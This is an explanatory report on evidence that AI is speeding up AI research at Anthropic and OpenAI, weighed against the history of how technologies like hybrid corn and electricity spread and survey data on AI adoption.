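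The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, which also make a lasting change of pace more plausible than a single jump.

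The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's older models may have scored worse than they should have, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

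Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, so some of the acceleration may be the company catching up, which is weak evidence of how fast the world's best models are improving. Figures from OpenAI are consistent with a smaller change. On OpenAI's own version of the index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods and tests differ, so the 17% gap is only a rough guide, but it is far short of a doubling.

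Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks can score, and METR doesn't know how far it extends to messier work.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. If the true pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% means that AI adds about a quarter to the old pace.

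METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the speed-up other than AI. It is much less sure about the other possible causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI, and METR thinks other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025.

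According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. This conflicts less with METR's finding than it may seem, because METR rules out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. When a company spends more on running agents, the money is an input and the agents' work is AI's contribution, so analysts could credit the same progress to either spending or AI.

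Readers can't settle the question from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

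The 80% is therefore the judgement of a few well-informed outsiders, and METR disclosed some reasons to treat it with caution. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research. In an August report, the company wrote that the speedup was significant but not yet a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that in the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR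 agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress during the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas for better algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck. This bears directly on the dispute about whether experiments set a ceiling on research, where Whitfill and Wu's data could support either answer. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its final view.

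### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment.

Suppose larger training runs and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling total progress means reaching four units a year. Since training compute isn't growing any faster, better algorithms have to supply three of those units, so research on algorithms must go three times as fast.

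If labour and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling output takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine to allow for a smaller speed-up or a smaller contribution from AI. She then raises her guess to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher working in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside.

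Anthropic's staff voted by emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. Cotra notes that this matches her figure. METR rightly treats the polls as very weak evidence, given how badly the developers in its first trial judged their own speed.

Lines of code give a more objective starting point, though a crude one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa tried to work out what it means for research. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI gives no help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, output then rises by the square root of eight:

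8^0.5 = 2.83

The answer hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Implied share of time spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
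| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code isn't much use by itself, so researchers would spend less time coding. They would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. At an elasticity of 2, they would spend most of their time coding, so they would need a much smaller speed-up to produce the same amount of code.

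The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. The central estimate, which is very uncertain, is 1.83 times as many. Dividing eight by that gives 4.4, which lowers Kwa's estimate of the overall gain to about two. People also use AI to produce code they would never have written by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. After allowing for such things, his central estimate is about 2.5, though not all of his colleagues at METR agree with it.

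A 2.5-fold gain in labour productivity is too small to double Anthropic's progress. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so the gain makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as in Cotra's argument, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. However, Kwa's estimate is for the second quarter, and code output had been rising quickly. It went from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to eight times. Kwa also leaves out any help with work other than coding.

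Other evidence favours the smaller numbers too. In the spring, Anthropic reported that its staff felt four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the company valued having its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, even in meetings and when thinking, and calls this very unlikely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked.

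OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, the headcount answer implies that agents make research about 32% faster, and the computing answer implies about 17%. If agents had made everyone ten times as productive, a team should have been willing to give up most of its members. People may answer the headcount question cautiously because it asks them to imagine losing colleagues, and the results may not apply to Anthropic, but these answers are still hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain.

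### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks than any other company. In September 2026, it announced that agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, measured by running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over several agents working at once. An agent that runs for eight hours counts as a full workday even if it produces nothing useful, so the figure measures how much researchers use agents rather than how useful the results are.

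By October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. The October rate would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models, but running agents takes up chips it could use for experiments, so it presumably thinks the agents are worth having.

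The success rates are more informative. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and doubled to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. These figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own. According to OpenAI's September figures, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

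In that September post, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Given a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, this must mean that the system can sometimes complete such long tasks. It could not be relied on to finish a three-day project unsupervised.

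Success depends heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths, the average success rate rises from 36% to 57% even though the agent hasn't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of its improvement. Its September data give this warning some support, since technical help and monitoring, both of which agents do well, were among the uses that had grown notably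 since January.

The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, because people hand over harder problems as they come to trust agents more. OpenAI has also seen researchers delegate longer and higher-level tasks over time. Having each new model attempt the same set of past tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks people give them.

### Naam's objection

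Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same data, which he uses to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For OpenAI, he raised the success rates to allow for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these figures with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five-point gain on the Epoch AI index, so forecasters can estimate a new model's horizon from its score. He finds that these estimates are 33 times too long for the work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for the work at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He adds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to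 October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap is widening.

Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, who may need ten times as long as someone who knows it. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to read the record of each session, estimate how long a person would have taken and decide whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions where the outcome is unclear. If the classifier's estimates assume an experienced OpenAI researcher, its 16 minutes might equal more than two hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a gap of more than threefold at OpenAI, as Naam points out.

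The 80% threshold probably accounts for much of the remainder. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as in Ord's first model, their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would determine their success rate at every other length. OpenAI's figures look quite different from what that model predicts.

| Length of task | Success predicted by a constant failure rate | Success at OpenAI |
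|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 97% | 86% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 21% | 35% |

Agents fail more often than expected at short tasks and less often than expected at long ones. Length evidently isn't the main thing that makes a task hard for them, which is consistent with the large differences in their performance between kinds of work.

This strongly affects the 80% horizon. An agent with a constant failure rate and a half-life of four hours has an 80% horizon of 77 minutes. If 15% of tasks also fail for reasons unrelated to length, for example because the agent can't use a particular internal system, the horizon drops to 21 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, no task would be short enough for the agent to reach an 80% success rate.

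The 80% horizon can also understate progress. Suppose the agent's half-life doubles to eight hours, and researchers respond by giving it slightly more awkward work, so that the share of tasks it fails regardless of length rises from 15% to 17%. The 80% horizon then rises only from 21 minutes to 25. Something like this may be why OpenAI's horizon grew so slowly while success on long tasks was rising fast, although nobody has published the data needed to check.

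So Naam is right that agents inside AI companies are far less dependable than benchmark charts suggest. A four-hour horizon on METR's chart does not guarantee that an agent will complete four-hour tasks in real work. His figures are weaker evidence about how much agents can do. At 50% success, OpenAI's horizon is roughly two or three hours, while METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Much of that several-fold gap could be due to the difference between newcomers and experts.

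Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 4.3 months, as they do on METR's tasks, closing the gap would take about 22 months. Naam mainly disputes that horizons on real work grow that fast, and the companies have published less than a year of data.

### What an agent that fails half the time is worth

Agents with a low success rate can still be useful, because the time they save depends mostly on what happens after a failure. For example, a researcher might give an agent a three-hour task with OpenAI's 46% success rate, spending 10 minutes on instructions and 20 minutes checking the result.

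| After a failure, the researcher | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| does the whole task by hand | 127 minutes | 1.4 times |
| spends an hour repairing the agent's work | 62 minutes | 2.9 times |
| spends 15 minutes putting the agent back on track | 38 minutes | 4.7 times |

The agent is equally unreliable in all three cases, so the intervention figures matter as much as the success rates. They show that people often rescue a task that would otherwise have failed, but OpenAI hasn't said how long this takes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so the 15-minute case is probably too optimistic for many tasks.

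Delegating short tasks to agents can also speed up research. If a 16-minute task takes two minutes to explain and two to check, and the researcher redoes the one in five that fail, the average is about seven minutes per task, a 2.2-fold speed-up. If half of a researcher's work can be delegated at that speed-up and the other half takes as long as before, the researcher finishes everything about 1.4 times as fast. With the 4.7-fold speed-up from the table, that figure rises to 1.6.

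Gains of this size are consistent with the trades OpenAI's researchers said they would make and with the lower part of METR's range, but they are well short of Cotra's factor of ten. For a tenfold gain, people would have to spend only a tenth of the time the work originally took on instructions, checks, repairs and everything agents can't do. Anthropic's unreleased models might be good enough for that in some kinds of work, but it would be very hard with success rates like OpenAI's.

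The calculation leaves out the benefit of work that nobody would have done without agents. An experiment that used to take two days to set up may not have been worth trying until agents made the setup faster. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents don't explain the whole increase. Extra experiments may also produce nothing useful.

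### Who has the ideas

On present evidence, agents speed up research mainly by doing work that people have already planned. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon be able to.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they said that people had come up with all of them and that models had only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, researchers working on post-training and safety gave the same answer. But some researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights.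 Another had thought of the main idea alone but couldn't get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.

These recollections suggest which parts of the work people still do, though there are too few to establish a trend and people may misremember who thought of what. OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than agents at choosing what to pursue and at judging the quality of code, data and writing. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced at OpenAI between January and August.

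As long as people have to supply the judgement, they limit how fast research can go. An OpenAI pretraining researcher thought people were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

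## How fast earlier technologies spread

AI companies can put a new model to work as soon as they have trained it, but the wider economy has usually taken decades to make full use of a major new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast for AI largely on this record. How well the record applies to AI depends on what caused the delays, because some of the causes may not affect AI.

### What sets the speed of adoption

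The use of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once most of those who would benefit have switched. The economist Zvi Griliches explained what shapes this curve by studying hybrid corn, a more productive seed that American farmers began planting on a large scale in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and farming district:

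share of corn land planted with hybrids = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−b × (year − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the year in which the share reaches half its ceiling, and b sets the slope. The share climbs from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in about four years if b is 1, and in about eight years if b is 0.5.

On such a curve, with b at 1 and a ceiling of 100%, the share takes 2.4 years to go from 1% to 10% and another 4.4 years to reach 90%. More than a third of that time passes before a tenth of the land has changed over. Low use in the first years is therefore weak evidence that a technology is spreading slowly, and rapid early growth doesn't show how high the ceiling is.

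Profit explained most of the differences between places in the adoption of hybrid corn. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. A 20% gain is ten extra bushels an acre on land that produced 50, but only four on land that produced 20. Farmers in Iowa, where yields were high, switched much faster than farmers in Alabama. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, use levelled off at 30% to 60% of the land because hybrids weren't profitable on the rest.

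A large gain is also easier to notice. Farmers doubted the new seed, and almost all of them first planted it on only part of their land and compared the harvests. This kind of trial works less well for AI that usually succeeds but occasionally fails badly, because a short trial may not include any failures.

Many farmers in the South adopted hybrid corn late because no suitable seed was for sale. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies began with the largest markets. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama didn't reach that level until after 1948. Developers of language models face a similar problem if they have to adapt the models separately to insurance claims, building permits and so on.

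### Two centuries of adoption lags

The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, MRI scanners and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It estimated the adoption lag for each technology in each country, which is the time between the technology's invention and its arrival there. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The journal version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extends the method to 31 technologies and finds an average of 41 years.

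These averages combine very different cases. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, but personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Rich countries also adopted technologies faster than poor ones. Comin and Hobijn estimate a lag of 25 years for steam and motor ships in the United States, and seven years for the internet in Singapore and Hong Kong.

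On average, a technology invented ten years after another had a lag 4.3 years shorter. This trend began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue indefinitely. If one technology had a lag of 14 years, the trend would give one invented 33 years later no lag at all.

This study is not a good reason to expect a 47-year delay for AI. The standard deviation of the lags is 39 years, and differences between technologies explain about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. The delay therefore depends heavily on the kind of technology, and the two camps disagree about what kind AI is. The estimates are also imprecise. In almost a third of cases, the estimated date at which a country adopted a technology was more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn discarded these results.

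Shorter lags don't necessarily mean that people soon use a technology intensively. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they use them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) measures the amount of use as well as the number of users, and finds that adoption measured this way no longer follows the logistic curve. A firm can have a new technology for years before getting much out of it, as happened with electric motors in factories.

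### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. They supplied about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity didn't accelerate until the 1920s.

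A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short, and arranged them by how much power they needed, with little regard for the order of the work. If a shaft broke, every machine on it stopped.

Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through the factory, use lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others.

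These changes usually required a new factory, and it made little sense to demolish an old one that still worked. Fast-growing industries therefore electrified first, because they were building new plants anyway. Electricity also had to become cheap, which happened as large regional utilities replaced small local generators. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that firms had to experiment to learn how to run the new factories, and that workers with more autonomy needed different training. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of small motors.

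Much of the forty years passed before electric motors were widespread, since they didn't supply most factory power until about 1920. Owners spent the rest reorganising their factories around them. If electrification is used to predict how long firms will take to reorganise around AI, only this second period should count.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make a useful technology look harmful at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms adopting a major technology spend a lot on retraining staff, redesigning jobs and developing new procedures. Statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly don't count the results as output.

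Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign how the firm works. Annual output falls to 90 units, so productivity appears to drop by 10%, although those ten workers are creating something valuable. After the redesign, all 100 workers make goods again and produce 130 units a year. Productivity then appears to jump by 44% in one year, and a graph of the dip and rise looks like a J. The statistics don't count the twenty years of labour spent on the redesign as a source of the gain.

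Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that the level of American productivity in 2017 would have been about 16% higher than the official figure if such hidden investment in computers and software had been counted. Disappointing productivity statistics in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence that it doesn't work. A useless technology would also produce the dip, so the statistics aren't evidence that AI works either. The theory doesn't predict how long the dip lasts, which depends on how much firms have to reorganise.

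### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Even after a sudden advance in methods, which they call invention, developers would still have to build products (innovation), and people and organisations would still have to learn to use them (diffusion), both of which are slower.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that general methods haven't removed the work of building products. Social media companies use powerful general models to choose what people see, but the surrounding systems can still contain about a million lines of code. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Developers may have to repeat the trial and correction in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

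This process slows further because an AI can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. As with self-driving cars, errors are serious enough to limit how much an AI can practise on real customers, even in ordinary work such as booking trips.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes endanger people. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because complex models are harder to test. A tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether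 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

The sepsis case is good evidence that testing can miss serious faults, and regulators have reason to be cautious. The survey of older systems is weaker evidence about language models. Simple methods may have stayed in use in those fields partly because complex ones are hardly better at predicting what a particular person will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that automation changes which work is valuable, because once a machine can do a task, the price of that task falls and people move to tasks machines can't do. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a related effect in past growth. Food and televisions became cheap, but they can't replace health care or education, so those services took up a larger share of spending and held back overall productivity.

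### How the position has developed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that giving hundreds of millions of people instant access to AI probably makes its diffusion only slightly faster, because access is only one step. Their main example was ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day.

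The example supports the distinction between access and use, but it also shows that a product change can quickly remove a barrier to use. After a year, most people still hadn't switched to the thinking models by hand. When GPT-5 began to choose between models automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

They also argued that AI might run into obstacles faster than earlier technologies did, because previous waves of software have already sped up the steps that were easy to speed up. The remaining steps are often slow because of regulation or because many organisations have to act together. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

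Software development has since become the main test of the theory, because it has few legal barriers and AI is unusually good at it. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. AI speeds up execution, but they argue that better AI alone won't overcome the resistance to automation in the other two parts. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan estimates that each part is about a third of the work. He says that AI now writes most code, but the number of software engineers is still growing.

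If execution takes a third of a worker's time and AI reduces it to nothing, the worker gets 1.5 times as much done. If AI also halves the time spent on deciding and delivering, the figure doubles to three. The long-run forecast depends on whether people keep doing the deciding and delivering. Yascha Mounk, who conducted the interview, asked why future AI shouldn't learn to choose worthwhile problems and check its own code. Employment figures from 2026 are evidence against the prediction that engineers would lose their jobs as soon as AI could write the code. But they reflect what AI could do by then, so they can't show whether future AI will learn those other skills.

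Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open to a discontinuity. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan again made an exception for recursive self-improvement, though he still expected no laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace for society. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by AI agents.

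### Which delays would AI avoid?

Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for the law journal Jotwell, thinks anyone who claims that AI will be unlike every earlier technology bears the burden of proof. That is a reasonable starting point, but the earlier technologies have to include some that are comparable to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI imitates it. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of diffusion, but argues mainly that slow diffusion wouldn't make AI normal.

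On speed, it compares AI to smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years. These are better comparisons than electricity for how soon people start using AI, because AI also arrives over existing networks and, for most users, on devices they already own. But they are worse for how soon firms reorganise, since nobody has to redesign a company to use a search engine. AI also faces physical limits, because running it in place of millions of workers would take a very large number of chips, even though the user may need no new equipment.

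AI can also help install itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers the point about a million lines of code by noting that AI had written about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, the firm doesn't have to wait for scarce programmers. It would be as if the seed in Griliches's study could breed its own local varieties. But somebody still has to explain the firm's unwritten rules, and managers still have to agree on who is responsible when something goes wrong.

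In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts a "drop-in remote worker," an AI system that joins a company much as a new hire would. Because firms already know how to use new hires, he expects such a system to be much easier to adopt than today's models. He thinks it may even arrive before firms have finished adapting to weaker models, in which case much of the economic gain could come suddenly.

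| Cause of delay in the past | Would AI avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Building networks and buying equipment | Mostly, for users, but data centres need chips and power |
| Waiting for old factories to wear out | Mostly, though old software and contracts remain |
| Adapting the technology to each place or industry | Partly, if AI can write the necessary software |
| Finding out whether it pays | Only where results are quick and easy to judge |
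| Redesigning jobs and workplaces | Only if AI can take over whole jobs |
| Safety testing and legal approval | No, unless governments change the rules |

Reliability matters most if AI is to take over whole jobs. People fail in familiar ways and usually know when to ask for help, so a manager can give a new employee a job without redesigning the office. An AI with the same skills but unpredictable failures would need new checks, new rules about what it may do alone, and somebody to take responsibility for it. Reorganisation of this kind slowed electrification. AI that became as dependable as a good employee would avoid this delay, though today's models can't.

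As Mounk suggests, new firms could also reduce the delay by organising themselves around AI from the start. The fast-growing industries that electrified first had the same advantage. But a new firm still has to win customers, raise money and get licences, and may take years to displace a large competitor. Most of the old delay would remain in hospitals, banks and government, which newcomers can't easily replace.

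Even if AI spreads through the whole economy as slowly as earlier technologies did, AI companies may adopt it quickly in their own research. Griliches found that hybrid corn spread fastest where the gain was largest and easiest for farmers to see, which is why Iowa adopted it faster than Alabama. AI research is much more like Iowa, because the companies stand to gain a great deal, already own the computers, and can test many improvements within hours.

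## How fast AI is being adopted

Most Americans aged 18 to 64 now use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, but only about 6% of Americans' work hours involve using it. Both estimates come from the Real-Time Population Survey, for which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 people in that age group every quarter.

### How many people and firms use AI

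The share of American adults who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who use it for their jobs rose from 33.3% to 45.2%, according to their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

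*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. According to Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024), it found that about 39% of adults were using generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. At work, however, generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. Personal computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, so the faster overall adoption of generative AI may mainly reflect how easy it is to try.

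Growth has slowed since the first two years. If use follows the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn, with a ceiling of 100%, then the rise from 44.6% to 61.8% in 21 months gives a slope b of about 0.4, and use would take a little over four more years to reach 90%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey found a fall in use at work, while Gallup and Bick's team both found continued growth.

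The share of firms that use AI is much lower. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports 21.7% for July, from WeWork's analysis of the same survey.

Firms don't expect a sudden change either. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared businesses' predictions about AI use with what they did six months later. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their predictions were much more accurate by the end of 2025, when over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% ended up doing so. Their more recent prediction of about 22% by autumn 2026 is therefore a reasonable short-term forecast.

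Europe looks similar on one official measure. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, for businesses with ten or more employees. The share using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, with 6.5 percentage points of the increase coming in the last year. Across countries, the share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

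A European Central Bank study of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries found that around 70% used AI to some degree in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). People can therefore cite official figures to argue either that AI is spreading quickly or that it is hardly spreading at all.

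### Why the figures differ so much

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American surveys from late 2025 that produced four very different adoption rates.

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

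Most of the difference between adoption estimates comes from what each survey counts. For example, an economy might have one firm of 910 people and nine firms of ten people each. Only the large firm uses AI, 40% of its staff use it, and each of them uses it for a tenth of their working hours. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it, 36% of workers use it themselves, and they use it for 3.6% of all hours worked.

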